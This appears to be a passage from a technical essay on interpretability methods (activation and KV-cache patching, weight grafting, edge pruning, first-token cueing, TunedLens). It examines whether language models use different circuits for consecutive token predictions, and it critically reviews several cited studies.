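Both tables record *necessity*, meaning whether the prediction gets worse without a circuit. *Sufficiency* is whether a circuit can restore the prediction by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda call the test for necessity noising and the test for sufficiency denoising. Noising runs the model on the Hamlet text and inserts activations from the Emma text, to see what breaks the answer. Denoising runs the model on the Emma text and inserts activations from the Hamlet text, to see what restores the answer.

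Noising and denoising can give completely different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. If an output requires two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough on its own, noising only one has no effect, but denoising only one restores the output.

At step t+1, recall and completion may well be alternatives, like the two copying routes in Llama-2-7B, since the title and the first name both point to "Shakespeare". Noising either circuit alone would then have an effect close to zero, but denoising would show that each circuit could produce the name. A claim that the circuit changed therefore rests on the necessity results in all four cells, and sufficiency tests help explain the results that are close to zero.

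Sufficiency is easy to overstate, because a restored component's activity already reflects the results of everything before it. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, since its activity in the intact run already depended on the head. Similarly, a late component that collects the output of both recall and completion would look sufficient at both steps. Circuit-level tests partly avoid this problem. *A Implies B* describes one in which the model processes an altered prompt with all attention heads frozen except those in the proposed circuit. The logit difference came close to its value for the altered prompt with no heads frozen, which suggests that the circuit's heads were enough.

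### Effects that begin one step earlier

At step t, the newest position holds "is", and at step t+1 it holds "William". If the researcher disables A at "is", the higher layers compute different keys and values for that position, which the cache keeps and attention heads use at step t+1. The simplest experiment, which disables a circuit at every position of a fixed text, therefore can't show whether an effect on "Shakespeare" began at "William", at "is" or as early as "Hamlet".

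A researcher can just as easily make the opposite error by disabling A only at "William", which leaves whatever A computed at "Hamlet" in the cache. The model may then seem to have stopped relying on recall when it is using a stored result.

Huang and Liu observed such a delayed effect. For one prompt, Qwen3-4B normally answered 17. They increased the activation of their neuron at the last position before the answer and removed the change before the model processed the first digit. The model still wrote "1", but then wrote "5" instead of "7". Because the first digit was the same, only the stored keys and values could have carried the change from one step to the next. They traced part of this route by replacing selected parts of the cache and the outputs of attention heads. At the shared first digit, they could restore 17 by replacing either the output of one head in layer 33 or the outputs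 of the other heads together.

The step that wrote the second digit also changed what it received. The two replacements contributed similar amounts at first, but their final effects on the log-odds between 7 and 5 differed by 0.119. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the later MLP layers fixed, the difference fell to 0.0025. The contents of the cache therefore can't fully explain the result.

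Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches between models to test how much of a model's behaviour comes from its cache. They trained three models on 12 behaviours, then had the original version of each model generate text from the trained version's keys and values, and vice versa. With the trained model's cache, the original model answered in German, a habit only the trained model had learned. The trained model mostly lost this habit when it used the original model's cache. Extracting data into a structured format depended mainly on the weights used during generation, and the trained model's cache was not enough to produce it.

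For dispositions such as giving harmful advice, patching the whole prompt had a much stronger effect than patching all but its last token. The forward pass on that last token predicts the first token of the answer, so this one position is part of both preparing the answer and writing it.

For the Hamlet example, the researcher should test step t+1 twice, once with the intact model's cache and once with the cache from a run where the circuit was already disabled. The first result shows what the circuit contributes at that step, and the difference between the two shows how much of the effect came from earlier steps.

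### Swapping weights at chosen positions

Patching at the last position overwrites what that position has already collected from others, so it can be hard to tell whether a component looks up a fact or passes it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, change the weights instead. They take a pretrained model and a copy trained further on new facts, then combine the two while processing a single text. For component c at position t, the weights are

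θ_c(t) = θ_c(finetuned) if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c(pretrained) if γ_c(t) = 0

where the researcher chooses γ. The model processes one token at a time, with the chosen weights in place, and stores the resulting keys and values. Later positions use them even if the weights have since changed back.

Nief and colleagues trained four small models on invented facts about films and tested them on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". Using the finetuned weights only at the actor's name and the last token of the prompt worked nearly as well as using them throughout. In some cases, one of these two positions was enough. The finetuned model can add the new fact to the actor's representation, where the pretrained model can retrieve it later, or it can recall the fact at the last token using a representation of the actor that doesn't contain it. Last-token recall was much stronger in Gemma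 and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

To test for necessity, they did the reverse and used the finetuned weights everywhere except at those two places. The right name then almost never appeared among the five most likely tokens, so the models needed at least one of the two routes. This doesn't show that the models needed both, and the cases in which one was enough suggest that they often did not.

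Last-token recall depended mostly on the MLP layers and the matrix that writes the attention heads' output to the residual stream. In a separate summary of the work, Nief reports that leaving out this matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

The last-token result isolates one generation step unusually well. All the earlier keys and values came from a model that had never seen the fact, so the fact must have come from that step. But Nief and colleagues scored only one token of the co-star's name. A test for a switch would fix that token in the text and use the finetuned weights only at the next step, to see whether the rest of the name follows. The method can also locate only what changed between the two models, because swapping a circuit's weights has no effect if further training left them untouched.

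### Scoring more than one token

Researchers who study longer answers need a way to combine the effects on several tokens. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes two. Both use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the intact model, P′ the patched model, p the prompt and w₁ and w₂ the two tokens of the answer, *next-token patching* measures

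KL(P(w₁|p) ‖ P′(w₁|p)) + KL(P(w₂|p,w₁*) ‖ P′(w₂|p,w₁*))

where w₁* is the correct first token. *Joint-token patching* compares the probabilities of whole answers, which comes to

KL(P(w₁|p) ‖ P′(w₁|p)) + E[KL(P(w₂|p,w₁) ‖ P′(w₂|p,w₁))]

with the average E taken over the first tokens that the intact model might write.

Suppose the intact model writes "William" with a probability of 0.9 and "the" (as in "the playwright") with a probability of 0.1. Patching a component changes the next prediction by 0.2 after "William" and by 3.0 after "the". The second term is 0.2 for next-token patching but 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.48 for joint-token patching. More than half of the 0.48 comes from the continuation after "the", which the researcher was not asking about. Next-token patching suits questions about a particular step. For questions about the whole answer, joint-token patching is suitable, though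 it takes a lot of computation.

The next-token score adds the terms from both steps, so a component that matters only at the first step can have the same total as one that matters equally at both. A test for a switch therefore has to keep the terms separate. KL divergence also saturates, as probabilities do.

Sun used next-token patching to compare types of problem rather than generation steps. Using gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, Sun estimated the importance of about 79,000 connections in 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The 64 importance rankings fell into about five groups, depending on factors such as which number was longer. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. With a looser standard of similarity, all the rankings formed a single group, which suggests a shared core of components. Because the importance scores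 combine all the tokens of an answer, they can't show whether the model relied on different connections for different digits.

### Prompts that tell mechanisms apart

Another approach uses two prompts chosen so that each suspected mechanism would produce a different word after patching, which avoids having to list components. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses it to study how models look things up in a list. The original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers take the vector at the last position of the second prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and insert it into the original run.

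If the vector contains a place in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original (the *positional* mechanism). If it contains the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the original (the *lexical* mechanism). If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie" (the *reflexive* mechanism). If the answer is still "tea", the patch had no effect.

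The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might already contain the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed "pie" in the second prompt to "cod", which the original prompt doesn't mention. A vector containing the finished answer would make the model answer "cod", but a pointer would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later, so the earlier vector had contained a pointer.

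With 20 items in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answers at the beginning and end, but only about 20% of them in the middle, where it became imprecise and often led to a neighbouring item. There the other two mechanisms took on more of the work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of item i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

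Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the three mechanisms favour, N is a bell curve centred on i_P whose width also depends on i_P, and 1{…} equals 1 for the favoured item and 0 for all others. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on where their items are in the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the probabilities of gemma-2-2b-it, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every item the same probability.

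This is some of the best evidence for a change of balance, because all three influences are visible in the logits of a single prediction. The patch affects only the last position, so the result also applies to a single generation step. But the balance changes between prompts, depending on where the answer is in the list. To find a change during generation, a researcher would have to repeat the patch at successive tokens of one answer. The patch also makes the mechanisms favour different items, whereas in ordinary text all three favour the same one, and the measured strengths may depend on this conflict. The lexical mechanism had more influence when it favoured an item close to the positional choice and less when it favoured one close to the reflexive choice.

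### How averages can imitate a switch

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of patching to 22 models and 29 tasks. They classified each prompt by the mechanism that matched the model's answer and called the resulting percentages the model's *mechanism allocation*. The positional mechanism accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B. Models that encode word order the same way in every layer used the positional mechanism more than models that vary the encoding between layers.

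Some answers match none of the mechanisms. Excluding them could distort the comparison, because an imprecise positional mechanism produces such answers. In a controlled experiment with small models, removing position information from some layers cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. If all the unmatched answers were positional, the ratio would still have fallen, from 0.72 to 0.43, so the finding holds.

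An allocation describes a set of prompts, however, and it can change even if no prompt switches circuits. Suppose that half of the prompts in a test rely only on circuit A at both steps, and disabling A lowers performance on them by 6 points at step t and 1 point at step t+1. The other half rely only on circuit B at both steps, and disabling B lowers performance on them by 1 point and then 6. Averaged over all the prompts, the effect of disabling A falls from 3.0 to 0.5 and the effect of disabling B rises from 0.5 to 3.0. These averages look very much like a switch from A to B, even though each prompt relies on the same circuit at both steps.

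Filtering can have the same result. Many studies keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, and a researcher who applies this rule separately at each step will compare two different sets of prompts. Averages can also hide real switches. If half the prompts switch from A to B and the other half from B to A, the averages may not change.

The researcher should fill in the two-by-two table for each prompt and count how many prompts show a double dissociation, because a typical response can miss some effects. For each of eighteen prompts, Huang and Liu used the median response of the other seventeen to estimate the effect of changing the neuron they studied. These estimates reduced the error in the predicted probabilities by 89% but failed to predict the change from 17 to 15.

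## A small trained model with separate circuits for consecutive predictions

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, make one of the most direct claims that a model changes circuits between two consecutive predictions. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, they found one circuit for the first prediction after a label and another for the second, with no shared connections. They also tested how the model responds to misleading labels, which gives separate evidence about the information it uses at each step.

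### Interleaved sequences

The model reads positions in a five-dimensional space instead of words. Each sequence starts at a random position x₀ and follows the rule

x_{i+1} = U x_i

where U is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a position without changing its distance from the origin. Every sequence has its own U, and the model has to infer it from the positions. Six positions contain enough information to calculate U exactly.

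Daniels and colleagues cut the sequences into segments and interleaved them in texts of 251 entries. Each segment starts with one label and ends with another. When a sequence returns later, it has the same labels and continues where it stopped. The labels change at random from one training text to the next, so the model can't memorise which label belongs to which rule.

A two-dimensional version is easier to picture. Suppose that sequence A moves 30° around a circle at each step and sequence B moves 70°. A text gives label A with the positions 0°, 30° and 60°, then label B with 10°, 80° and 150°, then label A again. The next two positions are 90° and 120°. Only the label indicates that the first is 90°, which continues A, rather than 220°, which would continue B. Once 90° is in the text, the label is no longer needed to predict 120°, because 90° is the next position in A but not in B.

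The main model has 2.42 million parameters and 12 layers with 8 attention heads each. It outputs a predicted position rather than a set of probabilities, and its error is the squared distance between that position and the real one. Always guessing the origin would give an average error of 1. Each test text contains ten positions from each of up to 19 sequences, followed by the label of one sequence and that sequence's next ten positions.

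### Recall by label or by observation

Daniels and colleagues considered two explanations of how the model resumes a sequence. It might use the label to identify the sequence and apply that sequence's rule at every step, or it might ignore the labels and infer the sequence from the latest position, which they describe as a Bayesian form of recall. The second method can't work for the first prediction unless the text contains only one sequence, because the newest entry at that point is the label itself.

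Results from training already suggested that neither explanation was complete. With five sequences in the text, the first prediction hardly improved until the model had seen about 25 million training examples, by which time the later ones had been improving for a while. After 62.5 million examples, the median error of the first prediction was about 0.015 however many sequences the text contained, but the later predictions became worse as the number of sequences grew. A label identifies one sequence as clearly among 19 as among two, so this pattern would be odd if the model relied on the label throughout. It makes more sense if the model has to work out which sequences could have produced the latest position.

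### Four misdirection experiments

To tell the explanations apart, Daniels and colleagues changed the test texts so that either the label and the positions conflicted or one of them became uninformative.

They first replaced the final label with another sequence's label. In the two-dimensional example, label B would come before 90°. The error of the first prediction then rose sharply at the stage of training where it normally falls, as expected if the model had learned to follow the label. The later predictions were almost unaffected. With two sequences in the text and after 20 million training examples, the error of the second prediction was about 0.02 whether the label was right or wrong. Recall by label therefore cannot explain the later predictions.

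In the second experiment, the label was correct but the first position after it was uninformative. Daniels and colleagues constructed the sequences backwards from a shared position, so that all of them reached it at the same time. In the example, B would have the positions 240°, 310° and 20°, and both sequences would then move to 90°. The next position, 120° or 160°, could be determined only from the label. With two sequences, the error of the second prediction was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 on ordinary texts, so the model could not use the label at that step even when no other information distinguished the sequences.

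The model didn't make good use of the positions either. Averaging the two possible continuations would have given an error of about 0.5. The third prediction was also much worse than usual, even though by then the text contained a position that fitted only one of the sequences. The unusual texts may have caused part of the failure, since independently drawn training sequences would almost never meet at one point.

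The third experiment placed a label that was new to the text before the continuation of a sequence that had already appeared. For much of training, the second and third predictions were as good as with the correct label. After about 30 million examples, shortly after the model had learned to recall sequences by label, their errors rose abruptly. The model had begun to treat the continuation at least partly as a new sequence, so the later predictions did not ignore labels completely. At the end of training, an unfamiliar label still affected the model one or more steps after it appeared, even though the model couldn't use a familiar label to choose between sequences.

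The fourth experiment instead put a familiar label before a new sequence. From the second prediction on, the model did as well as it did when the label was also new. The model can therefore start afresh without an unfamiliar label, although the third experiment showed that such a label can make it do so. Daniels and colleagues conclude that restarting may depend on both labels and observations. In their abstract, they claim "at least two" mechanisms, which fits these results better than the "two separate mechanisms" in the abstract of a closely related version, *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics*.

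All four experiments change only the text, so they show which information a prediction depends on but not which components use it. A single set of attention heads could search the earlier text for whatever fits the newest entry, finding the matching label when that entry is a label and the matching sequence when it is a position. The two predictions would then depend on different information because the input changed, even though the circuit stayed the same.

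### Pruning the model's connections

To look for separate circuits, Daniels and colleagues adapted a method from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. An *edge* is a connection through which one component reads the output of another. Edge pruning keeps the model's weights fixed and gives the edge from component j to component i a mask z_ji between 0 and 1. Component i then receives the input

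Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

where y_j is the output of component j on the real text and ỹ_j is its output on an altered one. A mask of 1 keeps the connection, and a mask of 0 replaces what passes through it. An optimisation procedure adjusts all the masks together, removing as many edges as it can while keeping the predictions close to the full model's, as measured by KL divergence. At the end, a threshold turns each mask into 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues tried the method on two small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered both circuits exactly.

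Daniels and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared error because their model doesn't produce probabilities. They used texts with five sequences to look for one circuit that makes the first prediction and another that makes the second. Then they set the removed edges to zero and measured the mean error of each circuit on both predictions.

| Model or circuit | Edges | Error of first prediction | Error of second prediction |
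|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| First-prediction circuit | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Second-prediction circuit | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit's error on its own prediction is small, though five times the full model's. On the other prediction, its error is 32 times that of the circuit found for that prediction. The two circuits share no edges. A prediction can reach the output only through an edge, so different components must write the final answer in the two circuits.

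### What the two circuits establish

The absence of shared edges is weaker evidence than it seems. Random sets of 200 and 40 edges from this model would share 0.24 edges on average, and about 78% of such pairs would share none. A circuit search, although it doesn't pick edges at random, can also find very different circuits for a single task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for two circuits in GPT-2 that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and penalised the second for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and they shared only 4.1% of their combined edges.

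Switching to squared error may also have lowered the overlap. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran edge pruning on the name task from different random starting points, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34%. After they replaced the KL divergence with a measure that scored only the task's answer, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. They suggest that matching the probabilities of the whole vocabulary makes the circuits look more stable than they are. The comparison with Daniels and colleagues is not exact, because squared error on a position uses all five coordinates of the output.

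Edge pruning, at least in its original form, can find shared circuits where they exist. Bhaskar and colleagues used it on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, to compare how the model evaluates logical expressions when prompted with instructions and when prompted with three worked examples. The two circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653. The circuit found with worked examples was right 87% of the time on worked-example prompts and 76% of the time on instruction prompts. The circuit found with instructions scored 75% on worked-example prompts and 79% on instruction prompts.

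The errors on the other circuit's prediction are therefore better evidence than the overlap. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a circuit extracted for one task may support another even when the two tasks' circuits share few edges, so each circuit has to be tested on both tasks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does this for pairs of language tasks. Its circuits for matching countries with their capitals worked in both directions, but most circuits reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour on a different task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran their circuit search on the small transformers they had trained to either copy or answer from memory. Unlike the circuits in their token-frequency experiment, these differed in what they could do as well as in their edges. The results of Daniels and colleagues show the same pattern.

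One reason for doubt is that the two predictions should share much of their computation. For both, the model has to infer U from the earlier segment and apply it to a position. The masks cover every position in the text, so each circuit needs its own way of processing the earlier segments and making the prediction. The model may do this computation twice, or it may have several routes for the same computation, with pruning keeping one route in the first search and another in the second.

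The pruning data came from only one *trace configuration*, a fixed set of sequence rules in a fixed order, though with many starting positions. In the paper's main tests, the final segment always continues the first sequence in the text. If that was also true of the pruning data, a circuit could make the first prediction by always continuing the first sequence, without reading the label. The 200 edges would then not be a circuit for recall by label. Daniels and colleagues say that further experiments should use more configurations and separate texts for finding and testing the circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues had already used separate texts in their own experiments to avoid overfitting.

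The pruned model also came from an earlier training run than the model in the misdirection experiments, and that earlier run used matrices drawn from a non-uniform distribution. Both models learned the same kind of task, so it would be surprising if they solved it in completely different ways. Still, the paper doesn't show in any single model both that the two predictions depend on different information and that they have different circuits.

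Pruning also mainly tests whether a circuit is sufficient, whereas a claim that the model changes circuits depends on whether those circuits are necessary. In an extreme example of this difference from Chen, Jin and colleagues, a circuit of only three edges chose the right name in 87% of sentences on its own. Removing any one of those edges from the full model still left it at least 99.8% accurate, while removing any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%. The model of Daniels and colleagues might similarly have other routes to the second prediction, so it might not need the 40 edges.

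The missing experiment would test for a double dissociation by removing each circuit from the full model and measuring both predictions. Measuring only the damage to a circuit's own prediction would not show that the circuit is specific to that prediction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components passed tests of necessity, but that removing them damaged other tasks as much as their own.

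Finally, Daniels and colleagues used teacher forcing, supplying the real positions after the label. This matters more here than for a language model because the predicted position is always slightly wrong, so free generation would give the second prediction a different input. Free generation would also remove the conflict from the first misdirection experiment. After the wrong label B, the model would tend to write B's next position, 220°, and from then on the label and the latest position would agree.

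### Translation in OLMo-2

Daniels and colleagues looked for a similar division in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with available checkpoints (copies saved during training). They gave each checkpoint two examples of a Spanish sentence with its English translation, then a third Spanish sentence to translate. They labeled the Spanish sentences "X:" and the English ones "Y:", so only the examples showed that the task was translation. Accuracy on the first token of the translation stayed low until about 50,000 training steps and then rose abruptly. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. Each accuracy was measured on 100 sentences, so the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

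Changing the labels to "Spanish:" and "English:" closed the gap completely. The earlier checkpoints therefore could begin a translation, but couldn't infer from the examples that "Y:" called for one. In another test, the final label was "Z:", which had not appeared before. Accuracy on the second token was about the same as with "Y:", while accuracy on the first varied wildly from one checkpoint to the next. (There is no right way to respond to "Z:", but Daniels and colleagues counted the English translation as correct.)

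These results resemble those from the small model, since an arbitrary label matters for starting the task but not for continuing it. They don't show that different circuits produce the two tokens, because Daniels and colleagues did not prune or disable any part of OLMo-2. A single translation circuit could also predict the second token more easily than the first, because the first English word shows that the answer is in English and narrows down what can follow. Similarly, the first token of a factual answer is often the hardest to predict.

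A model can also learn two predictions at different times because a single circuit grows stronger. Suppose a circuit adds 1 point to the logit of the right token at an early checkpoint and 4 points at a later one. If the right second token needs 1 extra point to beat its competitors and the right first token needs 3, the model will predict the second token correctly at the early checkpoint but the first only by the later one. The learning curves would look like two separate abilities, although the same circuit produced both. In the small-model experiments, the gap appeared in models with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. That result doesn't show whether one circuit or separate circuits produced the gap.

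If an early checkpoint can continue a translation but can't work out from arbitrary labels that it should start one, then continuing did not require that ability at that stage of training. A double dissociation would also require a checkpoint that shows the reverse. The early checkpoint also doesn't settle how the finished model works, because a mechanism that develops later may come to influence predictions that the model could already make without it. In the small model, for example, an unfamiliar label had no visible effect on the second prediction for most of the first 30 million training examples, but then began to affect it.

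## Factual answers of several tokens

Most names are longer than one token, so a model writes them in pieces. When asked where the Statue of Liberty is, it may write "New", then "York", then "City". The first token seems to require a fact about the statue, while the others could follow from the words already written. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes answering as two steps, in which the model selects an answer at the first token and completes it at the later ones. If these steps use different mechanisms, the model would switch during almost every long name, much as Daniels and colleagues found separate circuits for two consecutive predictions in their small model.

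### Supplying the first token

In their First-Token Cueing experiment, Sok and colleagues ask a factual question and start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer. The model then continues the reply, always choosing the most likely next token. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions that the models had to answer from memory. Because the cue gives away single-token answers, the main results cover only answers of two or more tokens. Another language model graded the replies, and it agreed with labels checked by one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200.

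The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of a model's wrong answers. The share was 40 to 50% in 13 of the models, including the largest, and lower only in the three that made the most errors. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, including 5.5% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1 8B. When Sok and colleagues gave this model longer pieces of the answer, the first token alone was enough to correct more errors than all the longer pieces combined.

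They also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, on one of the three question sets, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and fell sharply afterwards. Entropy also peaks at the first token of invented passages in longer texts. First-token entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than entropy at the second or third token. For first-token entropy, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a lower value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.83 across the 16 models.

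These results would be unsurprising under almost any mechanism. Once a model has written "Jane", it will be nearly certain of "Austen" whether or not Austen is the right answer, so the entropy at the second token is low and a poor indicator of correctness. The first token does not always determine whether the answer is correct, since in an average of 7.4% of the errors, the model's own first choice was the correct first token and the answer went wrong later.

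### What the cue gives away

The correct first token can help a model guess an answer it hasn't learned, just as someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore ran several controls. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the correct one raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. A neutral opening phrase changed the 8B model's accuracy by less than a point.

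The neutral-phrase control shows that starting the reply for the model doesn't help by itself. The other two controls are less informative than they look, because a reply that starts with the wrong token is very unlikely to become the right answer.

A fourth test, the crossed-cue control, is more useful. Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired those that called for the same type of answer, such as a place. They ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's. A question about an Olympic host city might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in the other. They compared cases where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer about as often after a correct start (74%) as after an incorrect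 one (78%). But in 66.7% of the questions, its continuation had lower average entropy after the correct start. For three other models, the figure was between 60.0% and 65.0%. Chance would be 50%.

This result implies that something in the question still influenced the later tokens. Every cue was correct for one question and incorrect for another, so a mechanism that completed names from the cue alone would have shown no preference. The influence may not have come from the fact itself, since a question about France could also make French names more likely in general.

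A further analysis supports the same conclusion. Sok and colleagues counted how many different answers in a dataset start with each first token. As a baseline, they had Llama-3.1 8B and 70B continue from each of the model's own likely first tokens, and counted a question as solved if any resulting answer was right. On questions where none of those candidates could lead to the correct first token, the cue beat the baseline by about 8 points if its token began only one answer in the dataset, and by 10 to 16 points if it began between 2 and 20. A token shared by 20 answers doesn't determine the rest of the answer, so the model must have used the question to choose. For tokens that began more than 20 answers, the lead fell below 2 points.

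The models often seem to have stored the fact even when they answered wrongly. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned in writing, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. With 16 attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses, but guessing alone would not easily explain why the cue and written reasoning tend to correct the same errors.

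The cue's benefit depends on the language and on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Sok and colleagues tested seven languages, and the cue raised accuracy in all of them for every model. The gains were largest in English and Spanish and smallest in Arabic and Russian. Qwen-2.5 72B improved by 18.3 points in English but only 3.7 in Russian. Its tokenizer makes the first token a single character in 88% of the Russian answers and 47% of the English ones, and one Cyrillic letter narrows down a name much less than a Korean or Chinese character does. Within English, too, the model's gain in exactly matching answers was 8.1 points when the first token had one character and 16.6 when it had four or more.

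These differences are a problem for the view that models switch from selecting an answer to completing it after the first token. A Russian name that starts with a one-letter token is still largely undetermined at the second step. If there is a boundary, it probably comes once the text has narrowed the options enough, which may be several tokens into the answer.

Cueing provides behavioural evidence, because it changes the text a model receives and measures the text it writes, without observing or disabling any component. Sok and colleagues say they identify recall failures from behaviour, not internal states. Their results show that starting an answer is often the hard part and that the question still matters once the answer has begun. Either a single circuit or two circuits that both respond to the question could produce this behaviour.

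### Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, looked inside four models while they recalled facts. They used TunedLens, a tool that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into a score for each vocabulary token, as if the model had to answer at that point. For layer ℓ, the scores are

W_U · Norm(A_ℓ x(ℓ) + b_ℓ)

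where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at the newest position and W_U is the model's own output matrix. Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ act as a translator, because intermediate layers may represent information differently from the last one. Training adjusts the translator of each layer until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

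Gupta and colleagues tested models on facts with answers of one, two or three tokens. For each token in the answers a model got right, they recorded the earliest layer at which that token had the highest score. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, the first token of a multi-token answer reached the highest score at around layer 25 on average. Later tokens did so at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages were around layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Single-token answers reached the highest score at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B.

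Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more layers because the model also has to anticipate the tokens that follow. But tokenizers tend to give common words their own token, so single-token answers may take fewer layers because they are more familiar. When the models recalled a wrong answer, the first token of a long answer no longer took more layers than a single-token answer. Later tokens still tended to become the top-ranked prediction at an earlier layer than the first.

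The ranks are a poor guide to mechanism. A lens can read information at a layer that the model may not use at that layer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models plan ahead in a text, found readable representations compatible with a plan in several models, but activation patching at the line break had an effect in only one, Gemma-3-27B. Gupta and colleagues ran their patching experiment on multiple-choice and sentiment questions, not factual ones. They also checked how often the top-ranked token at each layer matched the final prediction. Later tokens of an answer matched at earlier layers, but this check relies on the same lens.

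Early layers also favour common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens rank first more than 75% of the time, though they make up only about a third of the final predictions. To test whether the lens caused this bias, Gupta and colleagues trained a version of the lens that learned from "the" a thousand times less often. The word still dominated the early layers, which suggests that the bias is in the model. A common token can still rank first because it is common, before the model has computed the answer. A second measure, the layer after which a token stays first, partly guards against this and gave similar results.

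Each position also has its own set of prompts, which weakens the comparison between positions. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the average for the first token comes from 353 prompts and the average for the second from 2,085. The model evidently predicted the second token correctly for many facts whose first token it got wrong, presumably because the correct first token was already in the text.

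Even with identical prompts, one mechanism could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a single recall process adds 1 point per layer to the logit of the right token from layer 10 onwards. If the strongest competitor starts 15 points ahead, the right token takes the lead at layer 25. For a later token, the first token of the answer may have ruled out most alternatives. If the best remaining competitor then starts only 2 points ahead, the right token takes the lead at layer 12. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe their finding as easier predictions requiring fewer layers. They report the same effect in ordinary text, where words like "the" first become the top prediction around layer 5 and nouns around layer 20.

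### "New York City", token by token

The sentence "The Statue of Liberty is located in" shows where the two explanations differ. At the first step, the model has to use the subject, because "is located in" fits any place. If recall works as Geva and colleagues found, attention heads at "in" extract the location from the vector at "Liberty". At the second step, the text ends in "New", and only a few continuations are plausible, including "York", "Orleans", "Jersey" and "Zealand". After "New York", the main alternative to "City" is punctuation.

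If the circuit changes, components that complete familiar names predict "York" once "New" is in the text, and the model no longer needs the ones that recalled the location. Training might produce such components. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a model always receives the correct earlier tokens during training, so it can learn to predict the easy later ones without learning the plan behind the whole sequence. If the circuit stays the same, the model extracts the location from "Liberty" again at the second step, and "York" is easier to predict only because "New" rules out most alternatives.

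A patching experiment could separate these possibilities with a second text, "The Superdome is located in New", which continues with "Orleans". Both texts contain "New", so the researcher can test what makes the model prefer "York" to "Orleans" in the first one. One patch replaces the keys and values stored at the subject with those of the Superdome, but only for the position that holds "New", and leaves what the model stored at "is located in" unchanged. The other patch replaces what the model stored at "is located in" and leaves the subject unchanged.

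| Which patch shifts the preference from "York" towards "Orleans" | What the model probably does at the second step |
|---|---|
| Neither, even when combined | It completes the name from the visible words |
| Only the patch at the subject | It extracts the location from the subject again |
| Only the patch at "is located in" | It uses a result stored at the first step |
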